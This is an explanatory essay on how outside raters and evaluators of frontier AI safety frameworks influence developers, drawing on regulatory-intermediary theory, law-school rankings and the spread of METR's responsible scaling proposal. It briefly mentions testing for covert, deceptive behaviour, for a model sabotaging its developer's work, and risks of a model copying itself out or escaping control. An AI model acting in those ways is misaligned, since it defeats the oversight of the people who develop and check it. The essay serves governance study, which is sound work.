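# Indirect governance of frontier AI developers: how outside bodies that grade safety frameworks influence companies, and where that influence ends

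## Safety frameworks and the bodies that grade them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Since September 2023, a growing number of these companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify, measure, reduce and govern catastrophic risks from their own models. The main worries are that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, automate large cyberattacks or escape its developer's control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, counts twelve companies with such a framework. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework,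 and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework.

Several outside organisations now compare and score developers' safety frameworks, or test the models those frameworks cover. The private ones cannot fine a developer or forbid a release. They hope that a poor score will hurt a company's standing with recruits, customers or regulators, and that lawmakers will later adopt the criteria.

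In indirect governance, a party that wants to change a company's conduct works through an intermediary body instead of commanding the company directly. Some intermediaries hold authority that a government has lent them and can take back (delegation), while others have only the support of a government or donor that does not control them (orchestration).

### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, divides a complete framework into four parts. The division comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and it describes an ideal that existing frameworks fall short of.

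In the first part, risk identification, the company lists the dangers it will watch for, looks for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and works out how each could lead to harm. The lists differ a good deal. Google DeepMind's covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, lists biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Meta goes further than most in working out how harm could happen. It writes out threat scenarios, such as one in which a small group with little skill gains the ability to carry out complex biological work. Stelling and colleagues want companies to identify risks early because some of the harms could be irreversible, so companies may not be able to learn from accidents as they usually would.

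Risk analysis and evaluation, the second part, begins with a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the developer says it will accept. For biological risks a company might express severity as a number of deaths. No one can read such a quantity directly off a model, so the company needs two measurable stand-ins. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger (say, a model's score on a test of laboratory knowledge), and a key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work (say, the share of attacks that a filter stops). The company then ties a value of one to a value of the other:

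- If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.
- If the company cannot get the control indicator that high, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can. This is the pause commitment.

A company has to justify each pair with risk modelling that shows why safeguards of that strength keep the remaining risk below the tolerance, with a margin in case capabilities arrive sooner than expected. A company that states no tolerance still decides how much risk is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders have no stated limit to judge that choice against.

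Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, sets a capability threshold called "High" for biology and chemistry. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model reaches "High" when it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and appropriate security controls while it develops it. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards against the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. These if-then rules are easy to follow, but OpenAI itself decides how much help is meaningful and when a risk is sufficiently small, and readers of the framework cannot tell in advance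 which test result would settle either question.

Risk treatment, the third part, covers safeguards. Containment measures are the information security that stops a thief from copying a model, or a model from copying itself out. Deployment measures, such as filtering inputs and outputs or monitoring users, guard against misuse. When containment and deployment measures no longer suffice, assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to name these safeguards before they need them and to keep checking them afterwards, because attackers find new methods even when the model stays the same.

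The fourth part, risk governance, determines who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, but the company's leadership can overrule it. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove that power.

### Evaluators, raters and standard-setters

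Evaluators test models or inspect companies. Before a release, a developer may give an outside team early access to a model to test for particular dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that SecureBio examined biological risks, Apollo Research examined covert and deceptive behaviour, and METR examined, among other things, whether a model could automate AI research or sabotage its developer's work. Governments also run evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on testing that began in November 2023. METR has also begun to assess companies. Its *Why donate?* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the danger from AI agents developers use internally.

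All of this depends on access, which the developer controls. The terms the Future of Life Institute recorded include one under which evaluators may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their text, and another under which the company supplies its own summary of their findings.

Raters score documents and practices, and they can work without the company's consent. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent its survey to nine developers. Four did not answer, but the institute graded all nine.

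Standard-setters write the criteria that others apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers themselves, has published papers on the components of a safety framework and on how to set thresholds. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a newer body, wants outside auditing of developers to become universal. It is working on standards for these audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

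One organisation often does more than one of these jobs. SaferAI writes criteria and scores companies against them. It also helped G42 write its framework and then graded it, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests models, ranks them and has written a minimum standard for their safeguards. Raters also borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it grades frameworks, although its own panel of experts decides the marks. If both raters judge a framework weak, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

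### A document, a company or a model

Outside bodies can grade a company's published framework, its safety practices as a whole, or the behaviour of one model under test. Press reports often confuse these. According to a caption in The Independent's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study*, researchers had rated apps like ChatGPT and Gemini, but the Future of Life Institute had graded the practices of eight companies.

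SaferAI's current ratings assess only a company's safety framework. Its first round, in 2024, counted everything a company made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. Stelling and colleagues dropped that material because a paper may record something a company did only once, while a framework commits it to continue. Large companies also publish more, which had given them an advantage in the ratings. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower scope underrates developers that are careful in practice but have thin frameworks, and overrates those that write good frameworks but follow them poorly.

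A company's rank can depend on what the rater grades. SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, a rating project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rank it below. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the scope of the ratings. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave the company free to decide later. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch also give credit for things outside the framework, such as published safety research.

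The choice also affects which companies get graded. SaferAI covers the twelve companies that have published a framework, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver. The Future of Life Institute selects companies mainly by how capable their models are, so it includes DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, none of which has published a full framework. Only five companies appear on both lists.

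Outside bodies also grade individual models. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the "safest frontier model" at the time because it scored lowest on the center's risk index. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how well their safeguards withstand attackers' attempts to get round them. Each result covers one model under one set of tests. When Anthropic released a new version of its framework with a weaker pause commitment in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's results did not change, and a good result for that model did not show what Anthropic would do with a more dangerous one. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), a conversation with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, AVERI's director Miles Brundage argues that auditors should therefore judge the organisation and not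 the single model.

The *AI Safety Index* combines all three objects in one overall grade. Of its six domains, one covers published frameworks and another includes models' results on outside safety benchmarks. The other four deal mostly with the company, including its testing, treatment of whistleblowers, research and lobbying. One indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company's overall grade can therefore rise because its model refuses more harmful requests, because its framework has improved, or because it answered the survey. To find out which, readers need the domain grades and the evidence behind them.

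### Who pays the intermediaries

Most of these bodies rely on charitable funding and have rules to protect their independence from developers, though the rules differ. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use, which would otherwise cost money. The Decoder reports that AVERI, by contrast, raised $7.5 million partly from staff at AI companies who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". Its other donors include the AI Underwriting Company, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) notes that AVERI, like METR, accepts usage credits from frontier developers but no cash.

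FAR.AI charges developers for testing, at market rates where practical. In *We are committed to transparency*, it explains that free testing would subsidize private firms. It caps this income at a tenth of its annual revenue. It also signs confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing what it found in a model before release. SaferAI depends on philanthropic grants. One grantmaker on Manifund, a platform for such grants, wanted to fund it but worried that working on standards, ratings and policy advice together would overstretch its young team.

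Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores developers, but on how much they disclose rather than how safe they are. Artificial Analysis, a private company, compares models mainly on capability, speed and price, so developers also compete in rankings where safety counts for little.

| Body | What it assesses | Evidence | Source of money | Public rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Companies' safety practices | Public documents, press reports, benchmarks, company survey | Donations | Yes, of companies |
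| SaferAI | Published frameworks | Text of the frameworks | Philanthropic grants | Yes, of companies |
| METR | Models' abilities; risks inside companies | Its own tests; access from developers | Donations; small EU contract; free model use | No rank of companies |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' safety practices (last update September 2025) | Public information | Zach Stein-Perlman's own project | Yes, of companies |
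| Stanford's transparency index | Developers' openness about their models | Developers' disclosures | University research centre | Yes, of companies |
| AVERI | Methods and standards for audits | Research with outside experts | Donations; usage credits | No |
| FAR.AI | Models' safeguards | Its own attacks on models | Philanthropy; capped consulting fees | Yes, of models |
| Artificial Analysis | Models' capability, speed and price | Its own benchmark runs | Commercial income | Yes, of models |

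The raters believe that their work influences companies. Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessment may push companies to improve, especially where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Cumming (2025) called the participation of five leading companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey a "win for transparency" in the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. But answering a survey demands little of a company, and the record on more demanding promises is worse. Drawing on the institute's findings, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that by July 2026, after several rounds of grading, the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

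Grades may have had some influence despite that retreat, since the companies might have retreated further without them. An improvement would be just as hard to interpret, because a new law or a rival's example could have produced it. A company may also improve its framework without changing its conduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes whether a framework is adequate from whether the company complies with it, and notes that the people who carry out a framework know far more about compliance than anyone else, sometimes including their own board.

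## Theory: how a body without legal power can change a company's conduct

A rater without legal power depends on others to act on its grades. Political scientists have studied how governments and international organisations work through bodies they only partly control. Their models are a good fit for some of the organisations that judge AI developers and a poor fit for others.

### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

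In the simplest model of regulation, a regulator makes a rule that a target, the party whose behaviour it wants to change, has to follow. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to form the regulator-intermediary-target model. The intermediary may supply expertise, help the target put the rule into practice, monitor the target or give outsiders a reason to trust the target. For example, the state requires honest accounts from a listed company, an auditor checks them, and investors who will never see the company's books rely on the auditor's signature.

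Regulators use intermediaries mainly because intermediaries can do things regulators cannot. A government may have no staff who can test an AI model for biological risks. It may also want a check that outlasts the current minister. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) gives the independent central bank as an example of this second motive. A government gives up some control over monetary policy so that people will believe its promises.

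### Delegation, orchestration and the governor's dilemma

The same article examines how the party in charge, called the governor, keeps an intermediary working towards the governor's goals. In delegation, the governor relies on a written or implied contract under which it defines the agent's task, pays for the work and monitors it. Because the contract is meant to control the agent, the governor can choose an agent for its ability and worry less about its motives.

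When indirect governance fails, it is usually because a capable agent cuts corners where the governor cannot see. From the 1980s, many municipalities hired private firms to run services such as the water supply, under contracts that covered price, quality and maintenance. Many of the firms persistently spent too little on maintenance, and many municipalities took the services back in the 1990s and 2000s.

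An orchestrator has no such contract. It looks for an organisation that already shares its goals and offers support in the form of money, guidance or public endorsement. It can make the support conditional, but it cannot force the organisation to comply. It therefore has to choose organisations for their motives and accept whatever ability they have. Abbott and colleagues describe foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation in Kosovo after the war. The local groups most willing to help were multi-ethnic and refused to take sides, so people on every side despised them. The donors could have made these groups more effective by encouraging them to take sides, but that would have undermined the reconciliation they wanted.

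Orchestration helps a governor who cannot get formal approval for a plan. Some member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to remain the only source of reports about outbreaks on their territory. The WHO enlisted new networks to spread the information anyway, and the states ratified these networks after they proved useful against the SARS epidemic. Raters who hope legislators will adopt their criteria are counting on a similar sequence, although they start without the mandate that the WHO had.

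Both arrangements involve a tension that four political scientists later called the "governor's dilemma": a competent intermediary is hard to control, and controlling it makes it less competent. Rare expertise, several sources of funding and a good reputation make an organisation useful to a governor, but also hard to replace or threaten. European governments had this problem with their banks. After 1992 they helped domestic banks merge and expand abroad so that foreign rivals could not take them over. As the banks grew, they depended less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many of them lobbied for European supervision to replace national supervision.

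Tighter control also has a drawback, because much of an intermediary's competence comes from its independence. If a ministry edited an AI evaluator's reports before publication, it would have complete control over their content, but few people outside the ministry would believe them.

### Where the bodies that judge AI developers fit

The clearest case of delegation is a licensed verifier, a private body that a government has approved to certify companies. The government can withdraw its approval. This arrangement carries the same risk that the municipalities faced with their water contractors, and the risk grows if the companies that need the certificate also pay for it.

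Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* adds that new verifiers have a rational incentive to certify too generously because they have little reputation to lose, whereas established auditors and law firms could damage theirs with a false certificate. She studies firms that help companies show compliance with AI laws, such as the New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. She is not writing about frontier developers, but a new verifier of frontier models would be in the same position until it had built a reputation.

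The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, which can direct its work and cut its budget. But the institute has to rely on developers' cooperation, because each company decides how much access to give it before a release. METR is further from state control. It has a small contract with the EU but is funded mainly by donations, so it could continue if the EU ended the contract. Most of the theory concerns the relationship between the governor and the intermediary, but for AI evaluators the relationship between the intermediary and the target is often weaker.

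Self-appointed raters such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute fit the model worst, because no state asked them to grade anyone and no state can dismiss them. Their donors can be treated as orchestrators, since they choose organisations that share their aims and support them without commanding them. This relationship also shows the typical weakness of orchestration, as when a grantmaker who wanted to fund SaferAI worried that its young team had taken on too much. But donors have no authority over developers, so the model still lacks a regulator whose rules developers must obey.

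The other way is to treat the rater as the regulator. SaferAI writes its own criteria and applies them, which makes it both a rule-maker and an intermediary. The legal scholar Timothy Lytton found that intermediaries in the American food safety system also sometimes make the rules, and that many standards emerge from dealings among numerous organisations without any single authority behind them. A 2017 special issue of The ANNALS on the model likewise describes it as covering more than state regulation. But when applied this broadly, the model no longer explains why the target would comply. A developer writes its own framework, and the rater judges it by a standard that the developer never accepted.

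In *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress that it matters who selects an intermediary and how. Raters select themselves, so they avoid the governor's dilemma, because nobody is trying to control them on the public's behalf. But nobody has a duty to read their findings or act on them either, so any influence they have must come from people who control something the companies want.

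### From a published grade to a company's decision

AVERI's director Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI takes standards for safety, incentives to follow them and evidence that companies do follow them. A rater can write a standard and collect evidence, but it needs an audience to create incentives. Some member of that audience has to see the grade, believe it, care about it and be able to act on it without giving up too much, and the company has to expect this when it makes its decision. Each audience is likely to fail at a different one of these steps.

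Grades could influence companies through their customers. Brundage imagines a "Consumer Reports for AI", named after the American magazine that tests household products. This would work only if buyers preferred a safer company strongly enough to accept a weaker or more expensive product, and if a company with a better grade offered something they could use. The first condition is doubtful for catastrophic risks. A driver gets most of the protection from good brakes, but a customer who leaves a careless AI developer bears all the inconvenience of switching and shares any reduction in pandemic risk with everyone alive. Buyers may also misread the grade. Langenbucher warns that the public may think a certificate covers more than the narrow question the certifier examined. Customers make the same mistake if they take a good grade for a safety framework as proof that the product is safe.

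Businesses that build on a model have more at stake because, as Stelling and colleagues note, they may inherit operational or liability risks from the developer. A large buyer can also write a safety requirement into a contract, and Brundage lists procurement by governments and companies among the possible incentives. A published grade would save such a buyer from having to do its own assessment of the developer. The pressure would come from the contract and would last only as long as the buyer insisted on the requirement.

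Investors and insurers have the clearest financial reason to study a grade, if it predicts losses they would have to bear. Brundage suggests that investors could examine a developer's safety before making large investments or loans, and that insurers could charge less to companies that meet a higher standard. But insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to show whether companies with good frameworks have fewer of them. An insurer's liability also stops at the policy limit, and a shareholder can lose no more than the investment, so neither has a reason to care about the full size of a very large disaster. Brundage himself is unsure that insurance against cyberattacks has been a great success.

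Investors might even prefer a worse grade. Safety raters see a binding promise to stop selling a model under certain conditions as a good sign, but the promise also threatens revenue. A shareholder would support it only if they expected it to prevent a bigger loss than it caused.

A grade can influence a company through its recruits and staff only if skilled people are scarce, enough of them would turn down an offer or resign over safety, and the grade tells them something they did not know. Stelling and colleagues did not measure how much a company's reputation affects its hiring. Recruits are more likely to be influenced than existing staff, because they have to judge the company from outside. Existing staff have seen how the company behaves, so a grade is mostly useful to them in internal arguments. For example, a safety team that has asked for a policy without success can show its managers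 that a rival scored better because it had one.

This channel can weaken over time. If the people who care most about safety all go to the company with the best grade, its rivals are left with employees who mind a poor grade less.

Comparison with peer companies makes it harder for a company to call a practice impossible. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one developer brings in outside auditors or publishes detailed thresholds, it provides evidence against the claim that such steps are premature and gives others an example to copy. This works only if a rival can adopt the practice without the same staff or business model, and dislikes looking worse by comparison. Comparison can also weaken standards, because several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standard, another can lower its own and stay within its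 published policy.

Some evidence fits peer influence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. But those six had signed in the first round, before most of the others, and some of the promises hardly apply to companies that develop few or no models of their own. The six might therefore have scored just as high without belonging to the forum.

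Journalists can report the grades to far more people than would read the table, which helps every other channel of influence. The grades have to be simple enough to report, and the reporter has to describe correctly what the rater graded. Legislators can do more than any other reader because they can make a criterion compulsory. Stelling and colleagues hope that assessments will show regulators where frameworks fall short and give campaigners material to use when they call for rules.

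Grades can also influence companies through the threat of regulation. If companies believe that poor grades make a new law more likely, they may improve to avert it. This incentive has two limits. The law would bind the whole industry, so each company would prefer that the others make the improvements. Each company also needs to improve only what legislators check, and they may not check much.

Brundage favours several independent incentives at once, partly because companies may differ in whether they fear lawsuits or insurance premiums more, and partly because several bodies are harder to capture than one. The incentives would be less independent than they seem if buyers, insurers and newspapers all relied on the same few raters, who already borrow indicators from each other.

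### Reactivity and the law schools

So far the argument has depended on a company becoming safer when it wants a better grade. Research on American law schools gives a reason to doubt this. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder examined how the rankings published by U.S. News & World Report affected the schools. Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them, so a ranking can change the schools it compares.

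The two sociologists describe two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A small or accidental difference may place one of two almost equally good schools above the other. Strong applicants then choose the higher school, donors and employers notice, and after some years the difference in quality is real. The second is commensuration, which means expressing unlike things on a single scale. A ranking combines a school's teaching, library and graduates' careers into one number. Readers can then compare any two schools at a glance, but the comparison leaves out whatever the formula omits.

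Schools responded to the formula as well as to the qualities behind it:

- U.S. News counted how many graduates had found work, and for a time a job in a beauty salon could count like a job in a law firm. Some schools also gave their own graduates temporary work.
- For years the magazine counted the entrance-test scores of full-time students only. Some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which raised the average without any change in who was studying there.

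U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules for reporting graduates' jobs, but Sauder did not think this had frightened the schools. "It's a continual game," he said in an interview about *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), his book with Espeland. He explained that each time the magazine improved a measure, people found ways around it.

Schools competed on the ranking even if they disliked it. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports on another article by the pair, who interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members. They concluded that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their position and that many spent heavily in a kind of arms race. One school can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so much of this spending cancels out. The spending also helps sustain the ranking, because a school that works hard to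 climb confirms to everyone else that position matters.

An AI developer has similar opportunities. Companies can learn from the criteria a rater uses to score the text of a framework only if the rater publishes them, and SaferAI also suggests specific improvements. A developer can use this guidance to plan real improvements, but one that only wants a higher score can add the missing sentences to its framework without changing its procedures. A rater cannot reliably tell from the document alone which the developer has done.

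The comparison also has limits. Law schools depend on students, and many applicants consulted one dominant ranking when deciding where to enrol. AI developers face several raters who disagree about the order, and no group of customers is known to choose among developers by consulting ratings. Developers are therefore under less pressure to game a grade or to improve because of one. A law school could also have responded to its ranking without gaming it, for example by hiring good careers advisers, who could raise its employment figure by getting graduates better jobs.

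### Which measures a company will adopt for a better grade

Whether a developer changes its conduct or only its documents depends partly on what each change would cost. As a first approximation, a company adopts a measure when the expected gain from a better grade exceeds the expected cost of the measure. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a developer could raise its grade by one step, and it values the resulting goodwill among recruits, customers and legislators at $6 million. Either of two measures would earn that step. The first is to publish a whistleblowing policy, which tells staff how to report safety problems without being punished. Drafting the policy and training managers costs $0.5 million, so the company publishes it and comes out $5.5 million ahead.

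The second is a binding pause commitment. Writing it down costs almost nothing, but the company sees a 10% chance that it will have to pause, which it expects would cost $500 million in lost sales. The expected cost is 0.10 × $500 million, or $50 million. The company declines because this is more than eight times the gain.

With the other figures unchanged, the company would accept the commitment only if it estimated the chance of a pause at less than 1.2%, since 0.012 × $500 million is $6 million. The table shows how other changes to the example would affect the decision.

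| Invented case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does the company commit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding pause commitment, as above | $6 million | $50 million | No |
| The company puts the chance of a pause at 1% | $6 million | $5 million | Yes |
| The wording has an exit that the company expects to use nine times in ten | $6 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Rivals must pause too, so a pause costs only $50 million | $6 million | $5 million | Yes |
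| A buyer offers a contract worth $60 million in profit on condition of the commitment | $66 million | $50 million | Yes |

On this theory, grading will win cheap disclosure sooner than costly commitments. The second and third cases also imply that the commitments it does win will tend to be ones the company does not expect to be expensive to keep. A promise to pause has a low expected cost while dangerous capabilities seem remote. If the chance of a pause then rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost rises from $5 million to $50 million, and a company that would lose only $6 million in goodwill by withdrawing the promise has a reason to withdraw it. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026, which fits this pattern but does not show that the company reasoned this way.

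An exit clause is profitable only if the rater gives it full marks. If the vague version earned half the credit, the gain would fall to $3 million, below the expected cost of $5 million, and the company would not adopt it. Careful scoring can therefore remove the reward for an empty promise, but the binding version would still not be worth adopting because it would cost $50 million.

Disclosure is also attractive because a company graded only on what it publishes can gain marks by describing what it already does. Wang and colleagues turned the companies' promises to the White House into thirty yes-or-no indicators and scored them using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero. They note that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish, and that most could probably publish more without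 harming their finances, reputation or security.

Their lowest average, 17%, was for the security of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Strong security is expensive, so the result agrees with the prediction. But a company may also withhold details of its security to protect it, and a score based on published information cannot distinguish that company from one that neglects security.

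The calculation leaves out the motives of the people in charge. Some founders and managers want to avoid a catastrophe for its own sake, and they may accept a costly commitment that no grade would justify. A company should also subtract the losses a pause would prevent, such as lawsuits after an accident, from the cost of the pause. If it put these losses at $450 million or more, the expected cost of the commitment would fall to $5 million or less, and even the small gain from a better grade would justify it.

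Without such motives, a company will accept the expensive measure only if something other than the grade changes. A large buyer can raise the gain by making a contract depend on the measure. Competitors can lower the cost by accepting the same limit, because a company that pauses alone loses customers to those that continue. A law can do both by binding every developer and fining those that break their commitments. The prediction would be wrong if developers adopted binding, expensive commitments after poor grades and kept them once they began to cost money, even though no buyer, competitor or law had given them another reason to.

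## How the safety framework spread from one evaluator's proposal into law

METR has influenced what AI developers write in their safety frameworks without ranking the developers. In 2023 it proposed an outline for these documents, and companies, governments and legislators have since used much of it. An outline can spread without grades because it saves work. A company that has promised a framework can start from an existing one, and a legislator can require what several companies already do.

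Document tracing is a way to study this kind of influence. It involves establishing who wrote something first, finding the same content in later texts, and checking whether the later authors could have got it elsewhere.

### Three documents in two weeks

METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, it proposed that each developer write down how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. METR called this document a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means making models more capable. It listed five components:

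- **Limits:** which findings about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling might be unsafe.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** how the company will catch early warning signs in time.
- **Response:** whether the company is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and it cannot improve its protections quickly.
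- **Accountability:** how the company makes sure that it keeps its promises, lets outsiders check and criticise them, and avoids changing the policy in a hurry.

In METR's example of a model that could help build biological weapons, a developer that could not prevent misuse would have to not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that could not prevent theft would have to stop developing more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

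The proposal also included an exception that let a developer keep scaling if it thought the risk from its rivals' scaling was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

METR expected that voluntary promises would not be enough. It hoped that several developers would adopt policies within months, that third parties would compare and criticise those policies, and that regulators would later draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had carried them out.

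A California bill and Anthropic's policy both appeared before METR published its own proposal. TIME reported on 13 September that Scott Wiener, a California state senator, had drafted a bill on AI safety. According to his office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the bill, SB 294, would have required developers to "practice responsible scaling" and to tell the state which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when adding new capabilities would be dangerous. It was an intent bill, which lawmakers use to gather comments before they write the full text. Anthropic's policy followed on 19 September, according to elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of forum posts. METR published its proposal a week later.

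The acknowledgements suggest that the idea came from METR, although the dates alone would suggest that METR copied it. Wiener's office named ARC as an organisation consulted on the bill, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also named ARC as the source of the idea at the Bletchley Park summit (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He added that he had written several drafts from scratch and had devised Anthropic's AI Safety Levels himself. These levels are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. So METR supplied the general idea and advice on testing, while Anthropic worked out much of the design.

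### A government asks and academics grade

In the same month, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In a later statement to the UK Parliament, a minister counted seven companies, including Inflection.

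On the day the six replies appeared, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices in nine areas against which readers could compare the replies. Six of the areas matched promises that many of the companies had already made in July. Another, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembled METR's proposal. Under it, companies should assess risks, set thresholds, decide in advance on safeguards for each threshold, prepare to pause, and submit to internal and external checks. Officials wrote that a threshold should be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached it. They said they had drawn on research institutes, academics, companies and civil society. They did not require any company to adopt the list.

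Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then turned the list into a grading scheme. Their paper, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by a Cambridge research centre, divided the list into 42 practices. A company received two points for each practice its document met, one for each it possibly met, and none for each it did not meet. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82% of the 84 available points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

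The standard came from the government, so companies could not easily dismiss it as the researchers' own invention. But the scoring was rough. Anthropic lost points on data controls mainly because it seemed to have misread a question about all training data as covering only user data. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded this practice too vaguely.

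Only Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy, and the researchers called on the other companies to make publishing one a priority. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said in the replies under review that they were preparing such policies, and both had frameworks by May 2024. The grading therefore did not give them the idea, though it may have hurried them.

### The Seoul promise and the Paris deadline

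The UK government then moved from asking for documents to negotiating a promise. Before the summit in Seoul, Donelan told the South China Morning Post (2024) that there would be "some agreements that we broker". On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the large American developers, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, G42 and Zhipu. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

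Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their safety frameworks before Seoul, and METR compared them in August 2024. Some other companies published close to the deadline. Amazon's file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests a last revision on 9 February. The xAI document that METR linked to in its March 2025 edition was still a draft, with 20 February in its file name.

Four more companies have signed since Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published documents, shows that twelve had a framework by the end of 2025. 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So ten months after the deadline, only ten of the original sixteen had done what they promised,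 and governments had no penalty for the others.

### What the twelve frameworks share

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements. The table matches the elements by content to the five components METR proposed in 2023.

| Component in 2023 | Element in the December 2025 comparison | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
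| Protections | Security of model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Evaluation | Tests that draw out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Evaluation | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Accountability | Procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

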